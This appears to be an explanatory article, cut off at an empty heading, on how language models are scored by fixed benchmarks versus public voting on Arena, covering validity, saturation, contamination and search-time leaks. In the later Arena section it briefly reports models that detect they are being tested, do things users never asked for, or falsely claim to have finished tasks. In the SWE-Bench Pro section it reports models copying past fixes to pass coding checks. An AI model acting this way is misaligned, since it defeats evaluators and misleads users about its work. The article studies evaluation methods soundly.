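# Crowdsourced human evaluation of language models compared with static benchmarks

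## What a fixed test and a public vote each measure

People score language models in two main ways. A static benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a fixed scoring rule, given unchanged to every model. In crowdsourced human evaluation, many people, usually members of the public, judge the models' answers, mostly to their own questions. The two methods measure different things, so a model can do well on one and poorly on the other.

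Developers make a language model in two stages. First they train it on a very large body of text, much of it from the web. The program predicts the next word or piece of a word, compares its prediction with the actual text, and adjusts its parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) so that later predictions are slightly closer. After this stage, the model can continue any text fluently but is a poor assistant, and it may respond to a question by writing five more questions. Developers then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as good answers to typical requests, to make it a usable assistant. Nobody writes the model's abilities in by hand at either stage, so there is no specification to consult. To learn whether a model knows any housing law, or whether this month's version is better than last month's, someone has to test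 it and score the results.

### A broken boiler, scored twice

A benchmark on housing law might include this question: who must keep the boiler of an ordinary rented flat in England in repair? The options are (A) the tenant, (B) the landlord, (C) the local council and (D) the energy supplier. The model picks one, and a program checks it against the answer key, which has B. The model's score is the percentage it gets right over a few thousand such questions. Nobody has to read the answers, which keeps the test inexpensive, and anyone with the same questions can repeat it. Partly for these reasons, tests of this type were still the most common way to score language models when Chiang, Zheng and colleagues surveyed the field in *Chatbot Arena* (2024).

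A tenant whose boiler has been out for nine days might want a letter to the landlord that is firm but doesn't sour the tenancy. There is no answer key for this request. On a public voting platform, the tenant types it in and gets letters from two unnamed models. One letter fills a page, cites the statute and sets a deadline. The other has five polite sentences and asks for a repair date. The tenant votes for the better one, declares a tie, or says that both are bad. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains that Arena, the largest of these platforms, reveals the models' names only after this choice. The comparison is called a battle, and the verdict is called a vote. The request, the two letters and the tenant's choice also form one record of preference data, which developers can use to train models as well as to rank them.

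The multiple-choice question shows whether the model can pick the right fact out of four, but it doesn't measure tone, length or tact, which are most of what the tenant cared about. The vote reflects all of these at once, but Arena's ranking measures what people prefer, not whether an answer is correct (The Next Web, 2026). If the page-long letter cites a statute that does not exist, the tenant may never notice, and the vote still counts. There is also no correct vote, since a tenant with a worse landlord might sensibly have picked the other letter.

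Validity is the degree to which a score supports the conclusion drawn from it. A score of 95% on the housing questions is decent evidence that a model knows who repairs boilers, but weak evidence that it will write a good letter. It therefore makes little sense to call a test valid without specifying the conclusion. Much of the dispute over benchmarks and votes comes from people drawing different conclusions from the same number.

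Reliability is separate from validity. A measurement is reliable if repeating it would give about the same result. The reliability of a score based on votes depends heavily on the number of votes. On 10 June 2026, Arena's text leaderboard (2026) gave two models from the Chinese company Moonshot nearly identical scores, 1431 and 1430. The first score was based on 8,173 votes and had a margin of 7 points either way, while the second was based on 61,974 votes and had a margin of 3. More votes make a score more reliable but not more valid, since ten million votes from people who never look up the statute would still only show, very precisely, which letter people like.

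(Moonshot's entries there are open-weight models, meaning that anyone can download their trained parameters, as with the company's Kimi series. Outsiders can rerun a test on exactly the same open-weight model years later. With a model that only its developer can run, they depend on the developer keeping that version available.)

### Who asks, who judges, and whether the questions change

"Benchmark or human vote" sounds like one choice, but it bundles three. Somebody has to write the questions, somebody or something has to judge the answers, and the questions either stay fixed or change. Chiang and colleagues sort evaluations by the last two. The launch announcement of the voting platform, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), has a comparison of methods that also lists where the questions come from. (LMSYS is the research group, rooted at the University of California, Berkeley, that started the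 platform.) Put together, the three choices separate evaluations that people tend to lump together:

| Evaluation | Who writes the questions | Who judges the answers | Do the questions stay fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, a knowledge exam | Students and researchers, largely from existing exam material | A program with an answer key | Yes |
| BIG-bench, a volunteer-written test | More than 400 researchers who responded to an open call | A program | Yes |
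| MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions | Researchers | A language model | Yes |
| Stanford's evaluation of its Alpaca model | Researchers | People | Yes |
| Codeforces, a series of programming contests | Contest organisers | A program that runs the code | No, each contest brings new ones |
| Arena | Members of the public | The person who asked | No |

MMLU and BIG-bench differ only in who wrote the questions. BIG-bench took tasks from volunteers, which gave it a much odder and wider range than a small team would have thought of, but once its organisers had published the tasks, it was as static as MMLU. Arena differs from both in who writes the questions, how answers are judged and whether the questions stay fixed. When a model ranks high in the public vote and low on an exam, the disagreement alone is not enough to identify the cause. The public may ask about other things, voters may reward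 qualities that an answer key does not, or the model may have been trained on the exam questions.

That last possibility is called contamination, which means that test questions, answers or close equivalents appear in a model's training data. If the boiler question and its answer are on a web page that went into the training text, a model that answers correctly may be relying only on memory. Fixed questions are vulnerable to this because they stay in circulation for years. They also suffer from saturation, which occurs when the best models score so similarly that the test no longer separates them. Ten models that all score between 97% and 99% on the housing questions may still differ a great deal as legal assistants. Both problems arise because the questions don't change, not because the test has an answer key. The programming contests also use a strict automatic check, but they have new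 problems every time.

The choice of judge is also a separate decision. MT-Bench has no answer key because its questions are open-ended and run over several turns of conversation. GPT-4 graded the answers instead, serving as an LLM judge, a language model that grades or compares answers in place of a person. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, describes this method as a scalable way to approximate human preferences that would otherwise be very expensive to collect. But the approximation has the limits of human preference as well as any quirks of the judging model. LMSYS had already gone further in an earlier evaluation, in which GPT-4 both wrote the questions and judged the answers.

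People can also judge answers to a fixed list of questions, as they did in the Alpaca evaluation. But arguments for public voting often conflate the claim that fresh questions are better than old ones with the claim that people are better judges than answer keys. The evidence for the first claim is mostly about contamination and saturation, and it doesn't support the second.

### From exams to Arena

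Fixed exams came first and were the standard for several years. Hendrycks and colleagues published MMLU in 2020, with roughly 16,000 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues published GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school-level arithmetic word problems, each with a single number as its answer. Developers quoted scores on both in nearly every model release, until the best models scored too close to the top to be told apart. DynaBench had already argued in 2021 for live tests with people in the loop. Chiang and colleagues acknowledge it as a forerunner in spirit, though it covered older language-processing tasks rather than chat.

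The situation changed with ChatGPT and the many freely available chat models that research groups fine-tuned in the months after it. LMSYS, which had made one of them, Vicuna, from Meta's LLaMA model, opened Chatbot Arena in late April 2023. Its announcement explained that requests to an assistant are often open-ended and that it is very hard to write a program to grade the replies, so people have to compare answers in pairs, which existing test suites did not do. The founders wanted a system that could handle many models even without enough data on every possible pair, place a new model after relatively few trials, and produce a single order in which, for any two models, one ranks above the other or they tie. These are requirements for a ranking, and none of them concerns whether the winning answers are true.

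A year later, Chiang and colleagues made a broader case against static tests with answer keys. They argued that closed questions miss the flexible, back-and-forth way people use assistants, that fixed test sets become contaminated over time, and that for many complex tasks a definitive right answer is hard to establish or does not exist. They asked voters to compare answers rather than grade them because thousands of strangers will not apply the same marking scheme, but each can say which of two answers is better.

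The first leaderboard covered nine models and about 4,700 votes from a single week. LMSYS ran the leaderboard and also had models on it, with Vicuna in first place and another in sixth. Voters did not see the models' names, so these placings are not a sign of bias. By January 2024 the site had collected around 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users on more than 50 models, including the leading commercial ones.

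The project then gradually moved away from the university. In September 2024 it left the LMSYS site for lmarena.ai. LMSYS's *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024) explained that the move would give it more independence. In April 2025 its leaders formed a company, Arena Intelligence Inc., to run it under the name LMArena. McKay's *Chatbot Arena Rebrands as LMArena, Becomes a Company* (2025) put its traffic at one million visitors a month. The next month LMArena announced 100 million dollars of seed funding and promised that commercial aims would never compromise community trust or good science. On 28 January 2026 the company dropped the "LM" from its name. Arena wrote in *LMArena is now Arena* (2026) that the platform had outgrown the old name, and by then people were also using it to compare work in design, search and coding.

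The most exact recent figures for Arena's size come from *$100M in eight months* (2026), by its chief executive and co-founder, Anastasios Angelopoulos. On 29 June 2026 he counted more than 700 million conversations, more than 82 million votes and more than 10 million visitors a month. Most conversations therefore produce no vote, since there is roughly one vote for every eight or nine of them. Visitors can also chat with a model of their choice. For a comparison with written exams, the relevant figure is the number of votes on text models. The text leaderboard of 10 June listed 6,820,793 votes on 366 models, about a twelfth of the total that Angelopoulos gave less than three weeks later. Much of the rest presumably comes from Arena's separate leaderboards for images, video, web development, documents and search.

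Other groups have adopted the format for specialist work. *DSArena* (2026) applies blind voting to complete data-analysis reports and lists two predecessors. In Copilot Arena, programmers compare code completions inside their own editors, and in SciArena, voters compare long answers to scientific questions that draw on the research literature. The voters on these platforms are closer to being experts, and the questions are narrower.

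Arena, which raised new funding in October 2026 at a valuation of $3.1 billion, no longer relies on preference alone. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) notes that the company now also measures factuality and the ability to carry out longer tasks. Its stated case against fixed tests has shifted too. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), Arena argued that a fixed benchmark stops working once a model detects that it is being tested. People choosing between two pleasant answers could easily miss the failures that Arena's new alignment ranking tracks. The same report says the ranking covers whether models do things the user never requested, attribute statements or facts to the wrong source, or claim to have finished a task when they have not.

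## How fixed tests stop separating models

Even if models never detected that they were being tested, fixed tests would still wear out through saturation, which sets in question by question.

### Fewer questions do the work

A question separates two models only if one gets it right and the other gets it wrong. When a 500-question test is new, a few hundred questions may separate the leading models. Each new generation solves more of them, and a question that every leading model solves adds the same mark to every score. After some years, every leading model may solve 450 of the 500, and their ranking then depends on the other 50. These include the hardest questions, but badly worded questions and questions with a wrong answer in the key also remain, because good models keep losing marks on them.

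Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, turn this into a simple model. In it, a question separates language models best when its difficulty matches the ability of the strongest ones. It separates them less as the two move apart, since all the models pass a question far below their level and fail one far above it. Keeping a test useful therefore means writing ever harder questions, which few people can do. Esposito and Zhang assume rather than prove that the cost of writing them rises more and more steeply.

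The physics test CritPt shows the effect. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models and combines the results into an index, adopted a new version of it in October. The company left out 30 of the 70 questions, which seven leading models had solved in all five attempts. On the remaining 40, GPT-6 Astra scored 72% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 61%. If both would also have solved the other 30, their scores on all 70 would have been about 84% and 78%. Leaving out the easy questions nearly doubles the gap in percentage points, but the models still differ by four or five questions, so the comparison is no more certain.

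### A one-point lead

Suppose one model gets 94% on a 500-question test and another gets 95%, which is 470 correct answers against 475. The 500 questions are a sample of all those that the test's writers could have asked, and a different sample would have given slightly different scores. The standard error is the typical size of that variation. For a model that gets a share s of n questions right, it is √(s(1 − s)/n):

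- at 94%, √(0.94 × 0.06 / 500) = 1.06 percentage points
- at 95%, √(0.95 × 0.05 / 500) = 0.97 percentage points

Together, these give the gap a standard error of √(1.06² + 0.97²) = 1.44 points. By the usual convention, a gap must exceed 1.96 standard errors, here 2.8 points, to be treated as more than luck. The one-point gap is well below that. By this formula, a test would need about 4,000 questions to tell the two models apart.

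The formula slightly overstates the role of chance, because both models answered the same questions and some of the luck cancels out. It is more accurate to compare them only on the questions that one got right and the other got wrong. In the most favourable case, the stronger model gets everything right that the weaker one does, plus five more. But if two equally good models differed on five questions, one of them would get all five right one time in sixteen. The usual threshold for statistical significance is one in twenty, so even the most favourable case is not significant.

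Suppose that 5% of the answers in the key, 25 of the 500, are wrong. A model that knows the correct answer to every question loses those 25 marks and scores 95%. A model that is right only 90% of the time could also score 95%, by getting 450 of the 475 correctly keyed questions right and giving the same wrong answer as the key on the other 25, perhaps because it has picked up the same misconceptions as the people who wrote the key. A model that scores 95% could therefore have a true accuracy anywhere from 90% to 100%, and the model with 94% may well be better. Above 95%, a model can gain marks only by agreeing with errors, so one that scores 97% has received marks for at least ten wrong answers.

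Real tests can have even more errors than this. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) reports a manual re-check of questions from MMLU, the 57-subject exam, and estimates that 6.49% of the whole set, or about a thousand questions, contain errors. In virology, annotators found problems with 57% of the questions they checked. The answer key was wrong for about a third of the questions checked, and others were unclear or had several correct options. Leading models later scored consistently above 90% on MMLU, according to Hudson's *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026), so errors could account for most of the marks they still missed.

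### How common saturation is

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measured saturation on 60 text benchmarks. They drew mainly on developers' own reports on new models, taking only tests that appeared in at least five of them. They call a test saturated when its top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest the test seems to allow. They call it stagnation when the top models cluster at a lower score, because a new kind of model may still pull ahead.

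Their index uses the scores of the five best models on each test. They divide the gap between the first and fifth scores by its standard error to get a ratio R, and the index is exp(−R²). The index is 1 when the two scores are equal and falls towards 0 as the gap grows relative to its standard error. Saturation counts as high from 0.7 and very high from 0.9. It was high or very high on 29 of the 60 tests, and very high on 14 of those.

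However, the researchers calculated the standard error in the index using the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself. They did this to keep the largest tests from dominating, since the tests ranged from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand. A 500-question test therefore gets the standard error of a test with about 22 questions. The table shows five of their tests, and its last column applies the ordinary formula to the same gaps.

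| Test | Questions | Gap between first and fifth model, in points | Saturation index | Gap in ordinary standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, mathematics problems | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 (very high) | 1.4 |
| LiveBench, regularly renewed questions | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 (very high) | 0.6 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming problems | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 (high) | 2.9 |
| TruthfulQA, questions that invite false answers | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 (moderate) | 4.2 |
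| Humanity's Last Exam, very hard expert questions | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 (low) | 8.7 |

On LiveCodeBench, the first and fifth models are 2.9 ordinary standard errors apart, a larger gap than chance would easily explain, yet the test counts as highly saturated. When Akhtar and colleagues used the ordinary formula instead, the tests stayed in much the same order, but only 18% stayed in the same category. A wide margin is defensible because public leaderboards use different prompts and settings, which adds noise that the number of questions doesn't capture. Still, the finding that some tests are more saturated than others is more reliable than the count of 29, which depends on where the researchers set the cutoff.

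A test's age and size predicted saturation most consistently. Among tests less than two years old, 43% were saturated, against 55% of those more than five years old. That trend is not statistically significant on its own, but age still stood out when the researchers analysed all the features together. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because more questions mean less noise in the formula. Tests written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. Multiple-choice tests were no more saturated than tests with free-form answers, so switching to open questions does not by itself keep a test useful for longer.

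Public and private tests had similar levels of saturation, and the researchers conclude that secrecy alone is not enough to prevent it. But only four of the 60 tests were private, too few to rule out a substantial benefit. Secrecy mainly protects against training on the questions, and models that have become good at a task will still saturate a private test.

### A coding test that OpenAI gave up

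SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from real bug reports in 12 open-source software projects. The model receives the report and the code and writes a fix, which a program then tests with checks the model never sees. OpenAI published this version in August 2024, after software engineers screened 1,699 tasks from an older version for flaws. Announcements of new models came to routinely include scores on it.

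In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, which raised the question of whether the remaining failures were due to limits of the models or flaws in the test. Engineers re-examined 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the 138, was a check that rejects correct fixes over details nobody had specified. In one task, the checks look for a function called "get_annotation", which the bug report never mentions, so a correct fix that used another name would fail.

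The 59.4% figure applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, which were ones its model had trouble with. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the test's 500. If those tasks were truly impossible and all the others were sound, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%, only three points above the best model at the time. Some models had nevertheless passed flawed tasks with the help of details memorised from training, and this contamination was OpenAI's other reason for giving up the test. Scores had little room left to rise even though the models had not mastered the task, so this is not a pure case of saturation. The research organisation Epoch AI's page on the test, *SWE-bench Verified*, now has the label "Flawed".

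OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew that advice less than five months later in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Leading models had gone from 23.3% to 80.3% on its 731 public tasks in eight months, and an audit suggested that about 30% of the tasks were broken. A model that failed every broken task could have scored at most about 70%, so models must have been passing many of them. One possible reason, according to the audit, is that some checks are so loose that an incomplete fix passes. Another is that some models copied solutions from the projects' own records of past changes. Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro after finding such copying, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

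Most tests fall out of use more quietly. The "legacy" list in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* includes MMLU-Pro, a harder replacement for MMLU, as well as MATH-500 and LiveCodeBench. The original Humanity's Last Exam, the least saturated test in the table above, is also listed because the company switched to a refined version with 1,000 questions in October. Hudson, who combined 452 public benchmarks to compare models for banking work, doesn't pick retirement dates. He weights each test partly by how widely the scores of the ten best recent models spread, so a test gradually drops out of the total as those scores converge. The early programming tests HumanEval and MBPP declined first on this measure.

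### When a test measures something else

A test can also fail because of poor construct validity, no matter how good the models are. Construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence about the ability or trait the test is supposed to measure. If it is poor, scores may differ widely between models and still mislead readers about that ability or trait.

BBQ, a test of social bias, may be an example. One of its items tells the model that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model may answer John, but so may an unbiased model that reasons carelessly. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. The models' ranking by BBQ accuracy was closer to their rankings on reasoning tests than to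 those on other bias tests. This doesn't prove that BBQ fails to measure bias, because the bias tests also agreed poorly with one another and may measure different things. But companies often report BBQ accuracy as their only figure on bias when they release a commercial model.

The same comparison casts doubt on some broader labels, such as "knowledge" and "reasoning". Rankings on knowledge tests agreed with rankings on reasoning tests about as well as rankings within either group agreed with each other. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that a general ability that helps with everything might explain this. The scoring method also affected the rankings. Among the tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, whether two tests both used an LLM judge was a better predictor of how similar their rankings were than whether they were meant to measure the same thing.

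Benchmark designers often don't address such doubts. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 articles from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, each of which introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. Only 53.4% of the articles gave evidence for the benchmark's construct validity. Most (78.2%) defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were open to dispute, such as those of "harmlessness". Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so the rest gave readers no indication of whether a one-point lead was due to chance. Arena does publish a margin of error beside each score, though the scores at the top of its ranking are also close together.

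These percentages are approximate because two reviewers who read the same article agreed only moderately. The review also leaves out tests that companies publish outside conferences, so the figures may not hold for the benchmarks in product announcements.

A saturated test can have good construct validity. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, generally valid for what it covers, and object only when people treat a high score as evidence of logical reasoning in general. If the best models all score near the top because they have mastered school arithmetic, the test has measured what it was meant to measure. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, likewise concludes that saturation does not make a test invalid but weakens any inference from small gaps between scores.

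### What a saturated test can still do

Whether a benchmark is saturated depends on which models it is used to compare. A question that every leading model answers correctly may still separate two small models that run on a phone. Desai and colleagues found only four of their 56 benchmarks on which the best model scored about the same as the median one. Their models included some with half a billion parameters and one with 685 billion. Models that different are much easier to separate than the first and fifth on a leaderboard, but the comparison is relevant to anyone who wants to know how much ability they would give up by choosing a smaller, cheaper model.

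Developers can also use an old test to catch regressions, which are losses of ability after a model is changed. Suppose a developer compresses a model to make it cheaper to run, and its score on a 500-question test falls from 95% to 91%. The standard error of that gap is 1.6 points, so the drop is about two and a half standard errors and probably real. Wrong answers in the key matter less here, because they mostly lower both versions' scores by the same amount. A drop to 92% would be just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, so the developer would miss smaller losses without also comparing the two versions question by question. The test is much less useful for detecting improvement, since a model that already scores 95% can gain at most five points.

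## How test questions reach training data, and what renewing the test changes

Contamination is harder to notice than saturation. When a test is saturated, all the leading models have nearly the same score, but a score that comes from memory looks like one that comes from ability. Contamination may also raise one model's score but not another's, which can put models in the wrong order on a test that still seems to separate them well.

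### How the questions get in

Test questions reach training data most directly as verbatim copies. Researchers publish tests for others to use, and people copy the questions into code repositories, forums, revision websites and other datasets. Developers who gather text from the web collect these copies too. They try to filter out known test questions, but the filters miss some. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) reports that at least 49.5% of the test questions from ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, appear word for word in the training data of the model Olmo 3. Olmo 3's developers had reported its scores on ZebraLogic, among other tests. The developers have since fixed the error, which outsiders could discover only because the model's training data are public.

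A test question can also reach the training data in different words. Suppose the wording of the boiler question from the housing-law test is nowhere in the training text, but a tenant has asked on a forum who pays when the heating breaks, and a solicitor has replied that the landlord does. A filter that looks for matching words would miss the post, but a model that learns from it can answer the test question.

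Developers also train models on synthetic data, which is text written by other models. If one of those models learned a test's questions during its own training, its output can pass them on to a new model whose web data did not contain them. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) suspect a similar leak in a mathematics model called Math-Shepherd. It did much better on the arithmetic test GSM8K than on new questions of the same type, but showed little sign of having memorised GSM8K's text. Its developers had used synthetic data to train a second model that scored its reasoning steps, and this may have leaked the correct steps without the questions.

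A test score can mislead even when no test questions have leaked into the training data. A developer who knows that a test consists of short word problems with whole-number answers can collect thousands of similar problems, fine-tune the model on them, and keep whichever version scores best on the test. This is legitimate if the aim is to solve such problems, but the score then overstates how well the model handles problems in other formats.

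The last route bypasses training, because a model that can search the web may find the test question and its answer during the test. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, gave six sets of medical questions to Tongyi Deep Research, a model that searches the web in many steps, and recorded every page it opened. Another language model then checked whether each page gave away the answer. On the one test where people had labelled everything by hand, this checker raised no false alarms but missed about a sixth of the leaks.

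| Test | Questions | Share with the answer found online | Accuracy without search | Accuracy with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 24.3% | 72.5% | 87.3% |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 544 | 7.7% | 92.0% | 94.9% |
| Medbullets | 298 | 3.0% | 73.2% | 76.2% |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 2.7% | 89.0% | 91.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, biology and chemistry | 149 | 2.0% | 15.4% | 24.8% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 0.9% | 28.5% | 40.6% |

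On MedXpertQA, search raised accuracy by 12 points. The model found leaked answers for fewer than one question in a hundred, so nearly all of that gain came from looking up medical information. MedMCQA is older and exam websites have copied it widely, so leaks could explain a good part of the gain there.

Wang and colleagues put the inflation at up to 4%, but the evidence for that figure is weak. It matches the gap between the model's accuracy on all 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam and its accuracy on the 77 for which the search results gave no sign of the test. Those 77 may be harder, and with so few questions, chance could easily explain the gap. On MedQA and MedMCQA, the model did better on the questions with no sign of a leak. The step-by-step records are more convincing. In one case, the model was working towards one answer, then opened a page on the homework site Chegg that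 had the official answer and switched to it at once.

The amount of leakage also depends on the system. Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, while Tongyi did so for fewer than 3 in 100.

### When the words differ

The usual check for contamination is to search the training data for sequences of words that also occur in the test. OpenAI looked for matches of 13 consecutive words for GPT-3 and 50 consecutive characters for GPT-4. The search takes little enough computation to run on trillions of words, but only people with access to the training data can do it, and it misses some contaminated examples and flags some clean ones. It flagged over 90% of the examples in some reading tests used on GPT-3, which *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) cites as evidence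 of widespread contamination. When OpenAI's researchers looked at the matches by hand, they found the reading passages in the training data but not the questions and answers.

Paraphrases cause the opposite error. Spiesberger and colleagues tried to measure how many paraphrased test questions appear in training data, which they call soft contamination. They took all the data from the later stages of Olmo 3's training and a random 1% of the earlier web text, about 260 gigabytes in total. They converted every passage and test question into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content. For each test question, they took the 0.1% of passages with the closest embeddings and had a language model judge 100 of them from each of five datasets. A passage counted as a semantic duplicate if learning to solve the problem in it would be enough to solve the test problem.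 A stronger model then rechecked the passages the first had accepted.

They found at least one semantic duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 75.9% of the problems from Codeforces programming contests. They found none for MuSR, which tests reasoning about long stories such as murder mysteries. Standard filters removed few of the duplicates. For Codeforces, the best single filter removed 6.5% and all the filters together removed 10.9%. For MBPP, all the filters together removed 0.6%.

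The paper calls its shares lower bounds because the search covered only part of the data and the judge missed some duplicates. But false matches matter more when each problem has 100 chances of a match. If the judges wrongly accepted just 1.4% of the passages, about three-quarters of the problems would have at least one false match (1 − 0.986¹⁰⁰ = 0.76). In a hand-labelled sample, the first judge wrongly accepted up to 5.5%, so the Codeforces figure depends heavily on how many of these errors the second check caught. The MBPP result is more reliable because about 40% of the closest passages were duplicates, far more than such errors could produce.

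The MBPP duplicates are less clearly a leak. One MBPP problem asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and the matching passage is another programmer's function that does the same. This is a standard exercise that any large collection of Python code will contain. The duplicates reflect how ordinary MBPP's problems are as much as how its questions spread.

To measure the effect on scores, the researchers split each test in half, fine-tuned Olmo 3 on copies or duplicates of one half (the seen half), and tested it on both halves. They also gave it a related control test to see whether any improvement carried over. The results below are percentages of correct answers.

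| Test | Training on | Before | Seen half, after | Unseen half, after | Control test, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | Exact copies | 66.0 | 87.9 | 87.3 | 28.3, 27.7 |
| MuSR | Semantic duplicates | 66.0 | 87.5 | 87.9 | 28.3, 29.8 |
| ZebraLogic | Exact copies | 36.9 | 48.4 | 43.4 | 50.1, 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic | Paraphrases | 36.9 | 39.2 | 36.2 | 50.1, 49.3 |
| MBPP | Exact copies | 46.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 55.3, 49.2 |
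| MBPP | Semantic duplicates | 46.4 | 55.1 | 53.6 | 55.3, 67.0 |

On MuSR, the model improved by more than 20 points on questions it had never trained on, so it had not just memorised answers. It became better at MuSR puzzles in general but no better at the control, a different set of detective stories. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalization. A high score gained this way would reflect a real ability to solve new MuSR questions, but it would be poor evidence of general reasoning ability.

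The control is weak, however, because Olmo 3 scored close to random guessing on it, so only a large improvement would have shown in its score. Claude Opus 4.5 also wrote the worked solutions for the fine-tuning, and a better teacher led to larger gains, so part of the improvement may come from Claude's reasoning rather than the choice of puzzles. The ZebraLogic results are hard to interpret because about half of that test was already in the model's training data. On MBPP, training on semantic duplicates raised the control score by nearly 12 points, apparently because practice on ordinary Python exercises taught the model some general Python skill.

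A second experiment used a more realistic proportion of duplicates. From the MBPP results, the researchers estimated that about 4 in every 10,000 training examples duplicate any given test question. They fine-tuned three models on 10,000 ordinary examples, then repeated the training with 500 of these replaced by semantic duplicates of MuSR questions, four for each of the 125 questions in the seen half. After ten passes through the data, the contaminated models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the unseen half than the clean ones.

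For Olmo 3 there was no difference after five passes, and part of the later gap arose because the clean version got worse. The effect was steadier in the other two models, both from the Qwen family. But one training example in twenty imitated MuSR, a test for which the search of Olmo 3's data had found no duplicates. A share that high is realistic only for a test as ordinary as MBPP.

### GSM1k, a twin for GSM8K

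Someone without access to the training data can write new questions that closely match the old ones and compare a model's scores on the two sets. A model that does much better on the old questions may have learned them. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues at the data company Scale AI did this for GSM8K and called the new set GSM1k.

Human writers, working without language models, saw three GSM8K problems at a time and wrote 2,108 new ones, each with a given number of solution steps. A second person solved each one without seeing the intended answer, and the team dropped the problem if the answers differed. After this check and a general audit, 1,375 were left. The team then removed more until the answers were about as large as those in GSM8K, since models have more trouble with large numbers. The final set has 1,205 problems.

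Several checks suggested that GSM1k matched GSM8K well. People asked to pick the one GSM1k problem out of five succeeded 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, fourteen people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems, so the new ones were not obviously harder, though that is too few problems to rule out a small difference. Two early models whose training data predate GSM8K also scored about the same on both sets, but models of that age solve few such problems, so there was little room for a gap.

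The largest drops on GSM1k were about 8 points. The paper's first version gave 13%, which Al-Lawati and colleagues still quote. At 80% accuracy, the difference between two sets of this size has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so chance could explain a gap of 2 points but is very unlikely to explain one of 8. Almost every version of the Phi and Mistral models did worse on the new problems. The leading models of the time, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, showed little or no drop, and some Claude models did slightly better on GSM1k.

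Even the models with large drops could do arithmetic. Phi-2's score fell by 6 points, but it still solved more than half of the new problems, about as many as a model 25 times its size. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score did not drop. The company probably had not cleaned the training data for that model alone, so Zhang and colleagues think strong models can solve the problems whether or not they have memorised some of them. If so, contamination does not always raise a model's score by much.

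They also tested memorisation directly. A language model assigns a probability to any text, usually a higher one if it was trained on that text. Models that gave GSM8K a higher probability per character tended to have larger gaps, with a rank correlation of 0.36. (The abstract gives the same figure as a squared correlation, which would mean a stronger link.) But two versions of the same Mistral model gave GSM8K the lowest and highest probabilities and had similar gaps. Llemma, a mathematics model, gave GSM8K a high probability and had almost no gap, though its developers had found a few GSM8K problems in its training data. Leaked text therefore explains only some of the gaps, and tuning models towards the test's format may explain others.

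Later work has found the same signs in newer models. *Residual Context Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports drops of 2–7% from GSM8K to GSM1k for the SDAR family of chat models. One model fell from 86.1% to 82.6%, a drop of about two and a half standard errors. The SDAR models are small, so the result doesn't contradict the finding that leading models had no gap.

*Excess Separability* (2026) points out that this method can't identify the cause of a score gap. The gap could come from memorisation, but it is just as consistent with GSM1k being harder in some way that nobody matched, or with a model having adapted to the surface conventions of GSM8K. The paper proposes an independent check, which is to train a simple classifier to tell the two sets apart by surface features. If the classifier does no better than chance, the matching worked.

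GSM1k could also serve as an uncontaminated counterpart to GSM8K for only a limited time. Zhang and colleagues kept it private but promised to publish it by June 2025, or earlier if three unrelated open models reached 95%. Scale AI now offers it for download as *gsm1k* on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. For any model trained since its release, a small gap between scores on the two tests may mean only that both were in the training data.

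### Cutoffs and traces of memory

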